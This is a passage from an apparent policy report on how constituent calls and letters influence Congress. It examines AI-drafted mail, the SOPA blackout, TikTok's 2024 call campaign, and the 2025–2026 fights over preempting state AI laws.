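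Some offices have set stricter limits. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan requires AI training, bars staff from uploading constituents' personal information and has her office run unannounced spot checks.

Better sorting tools exist, but House offices cannot easily connect them to their mail. Ken Ward, of the House's in-house technology team, said at the December 2025 hearing that developers had recently pitched tools that sort messages, identify constituents' sentiment and show trends in real time. A few vendors hold members' constituent data in systems that other companies cannot access. Ward's team has proposed a secure data store, controlled by the House, that members could open to other tools, but building it would take several years.

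Brazil's Senate already groups messages this way. Noveck told the same hearing that it invites the public to send questions for committee hearings, and that staff use AI to remove duplicates and cluster similar questions. In 2024 the Brazilian Senate received 69,000 questions for 440 hearings, or about 157 per hearing.

If House offices adopt such tools, campaigns will gain much less from varying the wording of their messages. Software that groups messages by meaning could put 200 differently worded requests to cosponsor the AI Kill Switch Act in one pile, as if they were form messages. That might still help the campaign if the software recorded which side each message took, which many offices don't do now. But a hospital engineer's letter about a real weakness in the hospital's network could end up in the same pile, and staff might read only the summary.

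Checking who sent a message is a separate problem. The air district's experience suggests that asking senders afterwards works badly, since only about 3% answered. Asking them to confirm by email before the office counts the message would probably work better, though a campaign that controls many email accounts could get around it. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin, 2023) discusses stronger measures, including digital identities and limits on how many messages one sender can send. An identity check would stop one consultant from inventing 500 constituents, but real constituents could still send letters they had barely read.

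### Whether offices will turn to calls and visits

The argument for a shift towards calls and visits is that they still take effort, which shows how much a constituent cares. In a hypothetical district, 50 people care enough about an AI bill to spend 20 minutes on a letter, and another 450 care enough to spend two. Before chatbots, the office would have received 50 personal letters. Now it could receive 500 that look much the same. Staff who take them at face value will think that ten times as many people care intensely, while suspicious staff may discount all 500. In both cases, the first 50 need another way to show how much they care, most obviously a visit or a phone call. Kreps and Kriner likewise expect legislators to discount the volume of text and rely more on district polls and town meetings.

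Vonnie Sandlan, who runs the office of the Labour MP Graeme Downie, said it had stopped answering "click to write to your MP" campaigns so that staff could concentrate on individual letters, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. This only partly supports the prediction, because the office still favours letters that look individual, which gives campaigns a reason to use more AI.

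Other public bodies are under similar pressure. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests. In almost all of them, AI wrote the text and people did the rest by hand. Their method can't show how much of each surge AI caused. They expect the greatest near-term risk in services such as courts and tax offices, where a complicated submission can win money. A letter to a legislator doesn't win its writer money, so individuals have less reason to send more of them, but organised interests still have plenty of reason to do so.

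Governments can respond by adding staff and software, or by making contact harder through fees, limits or requirements to appear in person. Schmitz and colleagues find that making contact harder is much faster but often reduces access for people who need the service. The House took a step towards adding capacity by buying Copilot licences. If software lets an office process ten times as much text, the office has less need to push constituents towards the phone.

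Evidence from federal rulemaking also suggests that easily produced text has not made written contact worthless. *DOCKET* (2026) analysed 42.3 million public comments on proposed federal rules and found that they did not fit the common belief that low-quality input swamps the process. Commenters brought specialised knowledge about a third of the time. When agencies rewrote a provision, they adopted commenters' wording in 11% to 26% of cases. However, agencies have a legal duty to consider comments and congressional offices do not, and an average over so many comments could hide a recent decline.

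*DOCKET* also tested what language models write when asked how a rule should change. Their responses sounded like public comments but mostly made the points that government and industry commenters make. They rarely made the points that unions, advocates or individuals make, even when the prompt told the model to write as one of them. A supporter who lets a chatbot choose the argument for an AI bill may therefore send a fluent letter that leaves out their own reasons for supporting it.

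Fluent writing may do little to make a letter more effective. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions from before and after a platform added an AI writing tool. Human raters scored a sample of 417 and found the later ones better written and more persuasive, but the petitions' outcomes did not change.

Much of the decline in the weight offices give to written messages may also predate AI. Kreps thinks the move from letters to email was a bigger change than the move from email templates to GPT-3. Offices that had already stopped giving much weight to large volumes of email, like the state legislators in the 2017 study of grassroots lobbying costs, have less reason to change their habits now.

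Phone calls may not remain a reliable sign of effort either. Schmitz and colleagues list voice synthesis among the technologies that could let an AI agent make follow-up calls for its user, and by 2023 scammers were already imitating people's relatives over the phone. Staff assistants have to take a caller's word for where they live, and they would struggle to detect a good imitation of someone they don't know. Visits are much harder to fake, but constituents who work shifts or live three hours from the nearest office would find visiting much harder than calling.

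## Two earlier mass campaigns on technology bills: SOPA in 2012 and TikTok in 2024

Large websites and apps have twice rallied their users to contact Congress about a technology bill, and in both cases nobody doubted that the callers were real people. In January 2012, Wikipedia, Google and thousands of other sites campaigned against two copyright bills, and congressional leaders shelved both within days. In March 2024, TikTok asked its users to call about a bill that could ban the app, and the House passed it by 352 votes to 65 the following week.

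### The blackout of January 2012

The House's Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and its Senate counterpart, the Protect IP Act (PIPA), would have let the Justice Department and copyright holders seek court orders against foreign websites that distributed pirated films, music and goods. The orders would have required advertisers and payment companies to stop dealing with those sites. The film and music industries wanted the bills, but internet companies objected that the broad definitions might force law-abiding sites to censor their users or close. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SOPA blackout* (2012), the Senate Judiciary Committee had passed PIPA unanimously in 2011, and 40 senators had cosponsored it. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, had scheduled a procedural vote for 24 January 2012.

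On 18 January the English Wikipedia replaced its articles with a warning about the bills and a tool for looking up members of Congress. Reddit also shut down for the day, while Google stayed open and linked to a petition. Estimates of how many sites took part range from 7,000 to 115,000.

The biggest figures for the public response come from campaigners. EFF, a digital-rights group that opposed the bills, reported that eight million people looked up their representatives through Wikipedia, seven million signed Google's petition, and its own site sent more than a million emails to Congress. The Wikipedia figure doesn't show how many people went on to call. A press estimate of 2,000 attempted calls per second at the peak is also questionable. That is about 75 times the rate that strained the Senate's phones in February 2025, so most of those callers could not have got through.

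Reports from individual offices varied. The Washington Times (2012) reported that Senator John Boozman of Arkansas, a PIPA cosponsor, received 1,500 calls and emails that week, and all but two opposed the bill. The office of Representative Ben Quayle of Arizona, who had cosponsored SOPA, told the Los Angeles Times that it saw no major increase in calls and emails on the day of the blackout, though piracy had been their main subject for weeks.

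### How many members moved

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that was tracking members' positions, counted 80 supporters and 31 opponents of the bills on the morning of the blackout. By early the next day it counted 65 supporters, 101 opponents and 41 members leaning against. It found no member who came out in favour that day. Most of the new opponents had previously said nothing, so the protest did more to make undeclared members take a side than to convert supporters.

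The economists Matter and Stutzer (2016), in *Does Public Attention Reduce the Influence of Interest Groups?*, collected members' statements over a longer period, from September 2010 to the end of February 2012. The table shows the last position each of 534 members took before the blackout and the last each took after it.

| Last public position | Before the blackout | After the blackout |
|---|---|---|
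| In favour | 69 | 3 |
| Against | 48 | 205 |
| Undecided | 30 | 43 |
| No statement in that period | 387 | 283 |

The number of supporters fell from 69 to 3. Of the original 69, 21 switched to opposing the bills, and most of the others just stopped talking about them. No opponent became a supporter. PIPA still had 33 cosponsors the day after the blackout, by a count that EFF cited. The later figures also include statements that members made after their leaders had shelved the bills, when opposing them carried no risk. ProPublica's overnight count excludes those statements.

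Matter and Stutzer also found that, before the blackout, members who had received about $30,000 more from the copyright industry than from technology companies were about 6 percentage points more likely to have publicly supported the bills. Afterwards, contributions no longer predicted members' positions. Only three declared supporters were left, so a link between contributions and support would have been hard to detect, but contributions didn't predict opposition either, even though there were 205 opponents. This is good evidence that public attention can weaken donors' influence. It doesn't separate the effect of the calls from that of the news coverage and the blackout itself, which also drew attention.

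### How much of the credit belongs to callers

Many members credited their constituents. Boozman said he had backed off because of the public feedback. ProPublica's *SOPA Opera*, a log of members' statements, quotes a Texas representative telling constituents that he was removing his name from SOPA because of "all the input so many of you have provided". Politicians like to be seen listening, though, so they may credit constituents even when threats from their party's activists changed their minds.

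Some Republicans did face that sort of threat. The day before the blackout, the Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, announced that it would score legislators on the bills, according to Ars Technica's *PIPA support collapses, with 13 new Senators opposed* (2012). The founder of the conservative blog RedState had already threatened to back primary challengers against SOPA's supporters. Gizmodo listed 18 senators who had newly come out against PIPA, including seven former cosponsors. Sixteen of the 18 were Republicans. If calls had been the only pressure, the list should have been more balanced between the parties, although it leaves out several Democrats who objected to the bill as written but did not reject it outright.

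The bills were also in trouble before the blackout. The White House had announced its objections the previous weekend (WBUR, 2012). Six Republican senators, including two cosponsors, had asked Reid for a delay the week before. Quayle withdrew his support the day before the protest.

Reid's behaviour is the best evidence that the protest mattered. At the start of the week he already knew about the White House's objections and the six senators' letter, and he still insisted that the vote would go ahead. The Heritage announcement, the blackout, the surge of calls and the defections followed, and on Friday 20 January he called the vote off. Lamar Smith, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, postponed SOPA the same day.

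Reid also needed 60 votes to end debate on PIPA, so 41 opponents could block it. Fight for the Future, which organised the protest, told IP-Watch (2012) that the number of opposed senators had risen from 5 at the start of the year to at least 36. Even if the group counted generously, Reid had good reason to think he would lose. Constituents probably deserve a large share of the credit for stopping the bills that week, but some of the world's most visited websites recruited those constituents, and conservative groups made it easier for Republicans to agree with them.

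### TikTok's prompt

Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the TikTok bill, H.R. 7521, on 5 March 2024. It required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app within about six months or lose access to American app stores. Supporters feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok to collect Americans' data or manipulate what they saw. The House Energy and Commerce Committee took up the bill on 7 March.

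On the night of 6 March, TikTok began showing users a notice that warned of a "total ban". It asked for their ZIP code and directed them to call their representative and demand a no vote, according to Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024). Some users found they could not dismiss the notice, although TikTok said they could close it or swipe it away, according to Platformer's *A new TikTok ban gains steam*.

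Nobody published a total for the calls. Some offices reported as many as 50, according to Semafor's *TikTok campaign against ban backfires* (2024). That is small compared with the 1,500 messages Boozman's office received in a week, or with a House office's usual weekly load. But calls tie up staff in a way that emails do not, and a senior Democratic aide told Axios that their office had turned its phones off.

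That afternoon the committee approved the bill 50 to 0. The House passed it on 13 March, with 197 Republicans and 155 Democrats in favour and 15 Republicans and 50 Democrats against, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 86*.

The Senate moved more slowly. Some influential senators wanted changes, and calls kept coming, including a few that threatened violence. In April, House Speaker Mike Johnson attached the bill to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The Senate passed the package 79 to 18, and President Biden signed it on 24 April. Because senators had to vote on everything at once, the tally is weak evidence of what they thought of the TikTok bill. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws in 2025 was also lopsided, and is also hard to attribute to callers.

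### Whether the calls backfired

The TikTok campaign plainly failed, but saying it "backfired" makes the stronger claim that the calls increased support for the bill.

Several people close to the events believed that TikTok's campaign backfired. A senior Republican aide told Axios that day that it was backfiring because members were livid. Semafor relayed a Politico report that it had enraged previously undecided members. The Dispatch's *How a Bipartisan Group Overcame the Odds to Pass the TikTok Divestment* reports that Krishnamoorthi, asked later how many votes the campaign had cost TikTok, said "a lot" but would not give a number. He was the bill's sponsor, and any legislator has reason to discourage such campaigns by saying they don't work.

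Most of the votes for the TikTok bill seem to have been in place before TikTok's users began calling Congress. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had begun work on a bill a year earlier. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *'Thunder run'* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, the drafters brought in the Justice Department and the National Security Council in November 2023 to secure the Biden administration's support. Justice Department officials then called Democrats to win them over. The sponsors introduced the bill before the users' calls began, and it already had broad bipartisan support that day, according to The Dispatch's reporting. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *TikTok on the Clock* shows that the bill had 20 cosponsors that day and that the committee had already given notice of its hearing and vote.

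The unanimous committee vote is the best evidence that the calls backfired, since members of both parties rarely agree so completely on a contested bill. The floor vote gives a rough idea of how large the effect might have been. About 16% of the representatives who voted on 13 March opposed the bill. At that rate, a committee of 50 would still have approved it, but by about 42 to 8. Anger at the calls might explain the difference, but so might the classified hearing that members attended on the day of the committee vote, or the committee's own part in drafting the bill.

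The calls may also have won TikTok some votes. Nobody published a count of members' voting intentions from before the prompt, so nobody can verify the claim by the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research centre, that "not one vote was shaken loose". Some of the 50 Democrats who voted no may have done so partly because young constituents had called. Others had free-speech objections or worried about losing young voters in an election year, and might have voted no anyway.

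The calls fell far short of changing the result. Leaders used a fast-track procedure that required a two-thirds majority, so about 75 of the 352 yes votes would have had to switch to defeat the bill. There is strong evidence that the campaign annoyed Congress but only weak evidence that it lost TikTok votes, and there is no sign that the bill would have failed without it.

### Why the two campaigns ended differently

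Axios (2024) later described TikTok's tactics as better suited to the technology debates of a decade earlier. That suggests Congress had become harder to influence, but the SOPA and TikTok campaigns differed in too many other ways for a comparison of the two to show this.

Callers in the 2012 and 2024 campaigns made very different impressions on congressional staff. In 2012, Boozman's spokesman said that messages in such campaigns often come from all over the country, but these came from Arkansas. Senator Chuck Grassley's staff noticed that few callers seemed to be reading from a script, which matters because staff discount scripted messages. In 2024, the office of Representative Ashley Hinson of Iowa reported that most callers "sounded like they were in middle school" (McCullough, 2024, *TikTok users call Iowa Congress members after app warns of congressional ban*). Children who live in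 the district are constituents but can't vote, so if calls work by warning legislators about the next election, calls from children carry almost no warning.

TikTok's callers also had little chance to learn about the bill. Most had presumably first heard of it from the notice, which called it a ban and didn't mention the option of a sale. Some staff dismissed them as uninformed or as pranksters, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails*. People had argued publicly about the copyright bills for months before the 2012 calls. *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) mapped 9,757 stories about those bills and found that small technology outlets, advocacy groups and individuals had led the debate before the traditional media amplified it. But not everyone who called in 2012 was well informed. A Minnesota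 senator who backed PIPA complained that people wrongly thought it would shut down YouTube, yet he still accepted the delay.

Both campaigns drew the charge that companies were misleading their users for profit. In 2012 it came from Chris Dodd, Hollywood's chief lobbyist, who called the blackout an abuse of power. The charge did little damage then, because the bills were about piracy and blacking out Wikipedia did not strengthen the case against it. The 2024 bill rested on a fear that a Chinese-owned app could manipulate Americans, and TikTok had just used the app to get them to call Congress. Gallagher said this almost proved his point. The sponsors' own statement wrongly accused TikTok of targeting users by location. Users had typed in their ZIP codes, as Axios noted in a correction. An AI company that used its chatbot to recruit callers against a safety bill would run much the same risk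 as TikTok, but a volunteer group asking for that bill would not.

Callers had stronger allies in 2012 than in 2024. Technology companies opposed the copyright bills and gave about as much to members' campaigns as the copyright industry did, roughly $1 million a month each by Matter and Stutzer's count. TikTok had plenty of lobbyists but few organised allies, while conservative and human rights groups backed the bill. Heritage Action, the political arm of Heritage, urged members to vote for it. The Heritage network and the White House had both sided with the callers in 2012, but both opposed them in 2024. Donald Trump came out against the TikTok bill on the day of the committee vote, but Republicans told The Dispatch that he never lobbied them.

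Members' formal commitments were a poor guide to which bill was more likely to pass. PIPA had 40 cosponsors in the 100-member Senate and a unanimous committee vote, but it failed. The TikTok bill started with 20 cosponsors in the 435-member House, but the majority leader, the Speaker and the president all wanted it passed and had settled their differences before anyone outside could object.

The drafters of the TikTok bill kept their work secret for almost a year because they feared TikTok's lobbying. An earlier bill aimed at the app, the RESTRICT Act, had 26 Senate cosponsors in 2023 and died after months of public criticism. SOPA's opponents had 12 weeks between the bill's introduction and the blackout to explain their case and find allies, while TikTok had two days before the committee vote and eight before the House vote.

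## The campaigns against a federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

To show that calling Congress works, AI campaigners usually cite the Senate's 99 to 1 vote, early on 1 July 2025, to remove a ban on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. Alerts sent that November credited the result to public outcry. People did call, but the ban's fate depended on a handful of Republican senators, who in the last few days before the vote also heard from lawyers, governors, child-safety groups and activists close to the president. Supporters of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, tried again in late 2025 and in 2026, under conditions different enough to help show what callers can add.

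### From the House bill to the Senate floor

The ban's supporters called it a moratorium, because states would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years while Congress wrote national ones. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea in 2024. House Republicans put it into the One Big Beautiful Bill, a 940-page budget bill that the House narrowly passed on 22 May 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, posted on 3 June that she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it, and that she would vote no if the Senate sent it back unchanged. In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, a reconstruction for The Verge, Tina Nguyen dates the start of the revolt among Trump's supporters to that post.

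The Senate was handling the bill under reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are not mainly about the budget out of such bills. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, got around the rule by making the moratorium a condition for receiving funds, as the law-firm blog Inside Privacy explains. Under the text that Axios (2025) described on 5 June, states that passed AI laws could not receive any of $500 million in broadband funds. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this approach on 22 June, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

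The broadband condition also gave opponents a new argument. *The AI moratorium*, a commentary from the legal think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), concluded that states might lose some of the $42.45 billion in broadband grants that the government had already committed to them. Advocacy groups quickly spread that warning, and Axios later judged that the link to broadband had backfired on Cruz.

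By late June, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was planning an amendment to remove the provision, and on Friday 27 June the office of Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told Axios that she would offer one too. Two days later she instead made a deal with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Blackburn accepted partly because she thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an issue of the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer.

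The deal lasted about a day. Most of the times below come from Nguyen's account.

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday 29 June | Blackburn and Cruz agree on the five-year compromise |
| Sunday, 9:55 pm | The Institute for Law & AI publishes its reading of the text |
| Monday 30 June, 8 am | The activist Mike Davis asks Steve Bannon for the first hour of his show |
| Monday morning, after Davis's hour | Bannon and Blackburn speak by phone |
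| Monday, 2 pm | Technology lobbyists hear that Blackburn may move to strike the moratorium |
| Monday, 6 pm | Bannon announces on air that she has left the deal |
| Monday, 8 pm | Blackburn confirms it |
| Monday, 9 pm | Blackburn files an amendment to remove the moratorium, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell |
| Tuesday 1 July, after 4 am | The Senate adopts the amendment, 99 to 1 |

The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. Advocates phoned House Republicans to keep the moratorium out. The House passed the Senate's version 218 to 214 on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day.

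### How many people called

Bannon built his programme, *War Room*, to get its audience to pressure Republicans during votes. On Monday he, Davis and other guests spent hours attacking the moratorium as "AI amnesty" for technology companies and telling viewers to phone their senators. Davis told Nguyen afterwards that "3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with their home state senators". No Senate office has published a count that would confirm these figures.

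Even if accurate, 9,000 contacts is a modest number. It averages 90 per senator, or about 170 each if they all went to the 53 Republicans. Davis said they "lit up" the Senate switchboards, but the Senate ordinarily receives 9,000 calls in about four to six hours, and at the peak in February 2025 it received that many every six minutes.

Tennessee has about 2% of the country's people. If *War Room*'s callers were spread across the states in proportion to population, about 60 of them lived there, and Blackburn would have received roughly 90 contacts. A conservative show presumably has more viewers than average in Tennessee, so she may have received more. Ninety contacts in a day about one provision would be enough for an office to notice, and is more than the Michigan experiment aimed at any legislator.

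Under Dickens's model, 9,000 contacts would have about a 1 in 240 chance of changing a typical outcome, and a 1% to 3% chance of changing a vote that everyone knew would be close. But the moratorium depended on a few senators, one of whom had publicly opposed it three days earlier, so each contact with their offices could have mattered far more than the average contact in the model.

Other groups had been organising for weeks. On 17 June Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) announced that more than 60,000 people had signed a petition against the moratorium. Several organisations gathered the signatures together, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. The signers are sometimes wrongly described as Common Sense Media's supporters, or as callers. A signature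 takes less effort than a call and is easier for an office to ignore. The 60,000 signatures average about 1,200 per state. Blackburn agreed to the compromise 12 days after the announcement.

People worried about catastrophic risks from AI also posted call scripts on discussion forums. One script asked senators to raise a point of order on the ground that the moratorium broke the Byrd Rule. A reader who knew the issue replied that the provision's backers were well aware of the rule, and that daily calls about procedure might not change any minds. The parliamentarian later accepted Cruz's rewritten text, which undercut most of the script's argument. The post containing the script also encouraged people to call Senate Budget Committee members from other states, though offices generally disregard calls from non-constituents.

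Unions joined in on the last day. *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, includes an alert in which the Writers Guild of America East told members to "Call your Senators NOW" and gave the Capitol switchboard's number. Nobody seems to have published how many members called.

### Why Blackburn left the deal

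Much of the opposition was already in place when Blackburn made the deal on Sunday, so it can't explain by itself why she broke it on Monday. It probably made her easier to persuade, but something must have changed in between. By Inside Privacy's count, 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and state legislators from all 50 states had opposed the moratorium. The governors' letter, which Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas organised, praised Trump's bill but objected to taking away states' power to protect their citizens. Sanders had been Trump's press secretary, which made her a useful ally for any Republican senator who wanted to oppose the provision without seeming disloyal. Child-safety groups had also opposed the moratorium for weeks.

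Arnold and Bullock (2025) made a new legal argument in *The AI Moratorium* that the compromise would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The compromise listed those laws as exempt, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers from AI imitations of their voices, applies almost entirely to AI, so a company could argue that its burden was disproportionate and that the exemption didn't cover it.

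The ELVIS Act was safe if the condition about burdens applied only to common law, the last item in the list. Arnold and Bullock thought the comma before the condition made it apply to every item. They also found it implausible that a general body of law such as common law would burden AI disproportionately, while a law written about AI easily could. They acknowledged that courts might read the sentence differently, but expected companies to sue either way.

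The moratorium's originators disagreed. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* held that the compromise simply named a few kinds of law that would be exempt, though it acknowledged that critics were still arguing about the closing words. No court had to settle the question. Who was right may not have mattered much to Blackburn, since she had just told Tennessee's musicians that their law was safe and probably did not want years of litigation over whether it was.

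Advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, according to Transformer. A coalition of more than 130 organisations made the same argument in a letter that day. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* quoted Arnold and Bullock at length. This was inside lobbying based on a technical argument about a draft text.

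Pressure from Bannon and Davis was also new. Bannon says he told Blackburn on Monday morning that his audience loved her and would make as many calls as she needed, and that she didn't have to compromise. Blackburn's office disputes that he persuaded her to leave the deal. If his account is right, the calls were more an offer of support than a threat. There also can't have been many calls by then, because the two spoke as soon as Davis's hour on the show ended. Lobbyists were hearing about her change of mind by 2 pm, while Davis's callers kept going "all day and all night", so many of the 9,000 contacts must have come after she had started to change her mind.

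Blackburn's changing wording is slight evidence that she had *War Room*'s audience in mind. On Friday her spokesperson talked about protecting "creators, kids, and all individuals". Her Sunday statement accepting the deal, as reported by PYMNTS, referred to "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". By Monday night she was warning that Big Tech could exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Censorship of conservatives was one of Davis's complaints about the technology companies and had little to do with the ELVIS Act. But Blackburn may just have been explaining to *War Room*'s audience a decision she had made for other reasons.

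The legal argument and the conservative pressure are hard to separate because they overlapped. Bannon and Davis told their viewers that the compromise contained a "semi-truck sized" loophole that would end protections for children and creators. This was a more strongly worded version of what Arnold and Bullock had published the night before, though Davis, a lawyer, may have spotted the problem himself. Either way, the callers were repeating a specific objection to the text, the one most likely to worry Blackburn.

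The 4 July deadline helps explain what happened next more than it explains Blackburn's actions. The White House wanted the bill by then, and the Senate was voting on dozens of amendments through the night. With another two weeks, Cruz could have redrafted the exemption and offered Blackburn a third version, but on Monday night he had only hours. Republican leaders also could not lose many votes and still pass the whole bill. The final House margin was so thin that the bill would have failed if Greene and one other Republican had switched to no. Dropping the moratorium let the leaders keep Greene's vote while giving up little.

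### Who gets the credit

Republican staff and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that the reversal was entirely due to Bannon and Davis. The lobbyists' account carries some weight because they were on the losing side and had no wish to flatter either man, but they were also confused about what was happening. Thierer, who had proposed the moratorium, told Nguyen on the day that the situation seemed to change every couple of hours. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, also said that events went much as Bannon and Davis described.

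Transformer gives more credit to AI safety groups, suggesting that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the coalition-building of Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Law & AI. AP describes a weeks-long campaign by many conservatives, including the Heritage Foundation, that had weakened support for the ban. Nearly every account comes from someone who took part in the events or relied on someone who did.

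The timing is consistent with the legal analysis giving Blackburn a reason to leave and the conservative activists making it politically comfortable. The callers' most likely contribution was making Bannon's promise of support believable. That effect depended on Bannon's large audience among Republican voters and his direct access to the senator. A group that can generate 9,000 calls but has neither should not expect the same result.

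She was also returning to a position she had held on Friday, and it is much easier to persuade a senator to return to her own stated view after one uncomfortable day than to persuade one to abandon it. The moratorium had never been certain to pass, either. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* notes that it got further than many of its own supporters expected.

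### What 99 to 1 counts

The amendment needed 51 votes. Democrats and the independents who sit with them had 47, so four Republicans were enough. By Nguyen's count, Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky brought the total to 50, and Susan Collins of Maine made it 51 when she signed on late Monday evening. Nicky Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, also names Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the Republican rebels. If Johnson's vote was firm and Collins would have joined without Blackburn, the moratorium could have lost even if Blackburn had kept supporting the compromise.

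So the last day's campaign needed to move one senator, or perhaps two. The other 47 or 48 Republicans who voted for the amendment did so after the result was clear. One was Cruz, who had written the Senate's version of the moratorium and still supported it. Once the provision was going to lose, senators gained nothing by voting on the record to override their own states' laws. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Woolf that everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren't there".

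Cruz suggested adopting the amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, according to Axios (2025). With a voice vote, the senators' views and the moratorium's defeat would have been the same, but campaigners would have had no 99 to 1 tally to cite. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote against.

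Trump's silence was another reason the rest of the party gave up on the moratorium. He had reportedly blessed the compromise over the weekend, and the moratorium's supporters hoped for a statement at about 1 am that would bring his loyalists into line, but he didn't make one. Davis says he had texted Trump and urged him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks. Two days after the vote, Axios (2025) reported that Trump had never said anything specific about the ban. If Davis's texts persuaded Trump, that was inside lobbying rather than an effect of the contact campaign Davis was running the same day.

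The lopsided vote later helped opponents of preemption, because a senator or lobbyist who wanted to revive preemption had to explain why it would get more than one vote out of 100.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, pushed to add it to the annual defence bill. Congress treats that bill as essential, so it attracts measures that might not pass alone. Campaigners expected a vote within days. They ran hour-long online sessions on 19, 20 and 21 November to coach people through calls to their own members and to the armed services committees, and gave them scripts and a list of offices.

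On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure but said he was still looking at others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Neither chamber voted on it, so this time there is no roll call to interpret, and no office published a count of calls.

The technology industry needed more Senate votes for this attempt. The defence bill was not going through reconciliation, so it needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Republicans had 53 seats and needed at least seven more votes from Democrats and their allies, all of whom had voted to strip the moratorium in July. Callers who persuaded a Republican to object made an already difficult vote harder to win.

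Trump endorsed preemption this time, and it still failed. That makes it a little less likely that the moratorium failed in July because he was silent, though the different voting threshold weakens the comparison. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the second failure mainly to the proposal itself. Scalise and Cruz had twice offered to override state laws without a serious federal standard to replace them, and both times this united child-safety groups, Bannon's wing of the Republican Party, AI safety advocates and the left against them.

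Trump responded by acting without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of their federal broadband money, which revived Cruz's idea from June. An order cannot repeal a state's laws, but it can make them expensive to keep. It also needs no vote in Congress, so the people who had spent November calling Congress had no vote to try to influence.

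Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado, facing suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, replaced its AI Act in May 2026 with a weaker, notice-based law before any court had ruled. It also reports that in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's original act as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. The administration also opposed new state laws directly. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that a Republican's AI safety bill was "unfixable", and the bill failed.

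In 2025, callers helped keep preemption out of two bills, but the administration then got part of what those bills would have given it. A fair account of the calls has to include that later gain. It was only partial because the executive branch could not impose a national ban, and many state laws survived.

### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

The third attempt came on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, while letting them regulate how people use AI. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and let independent auditors check every six months whether they were following those plans, with penalties of up to $1 million per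 violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Much of the 2025 coalition opposed it anyway. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, said she would applaud serious regulation of dangerous AI but would not accept restrictions on states. Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected to the preemption. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Two days later, more than 130 groups asked congressional leaders to reject the draft, in a letter that the advocacy group Demand Progress publicised in *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

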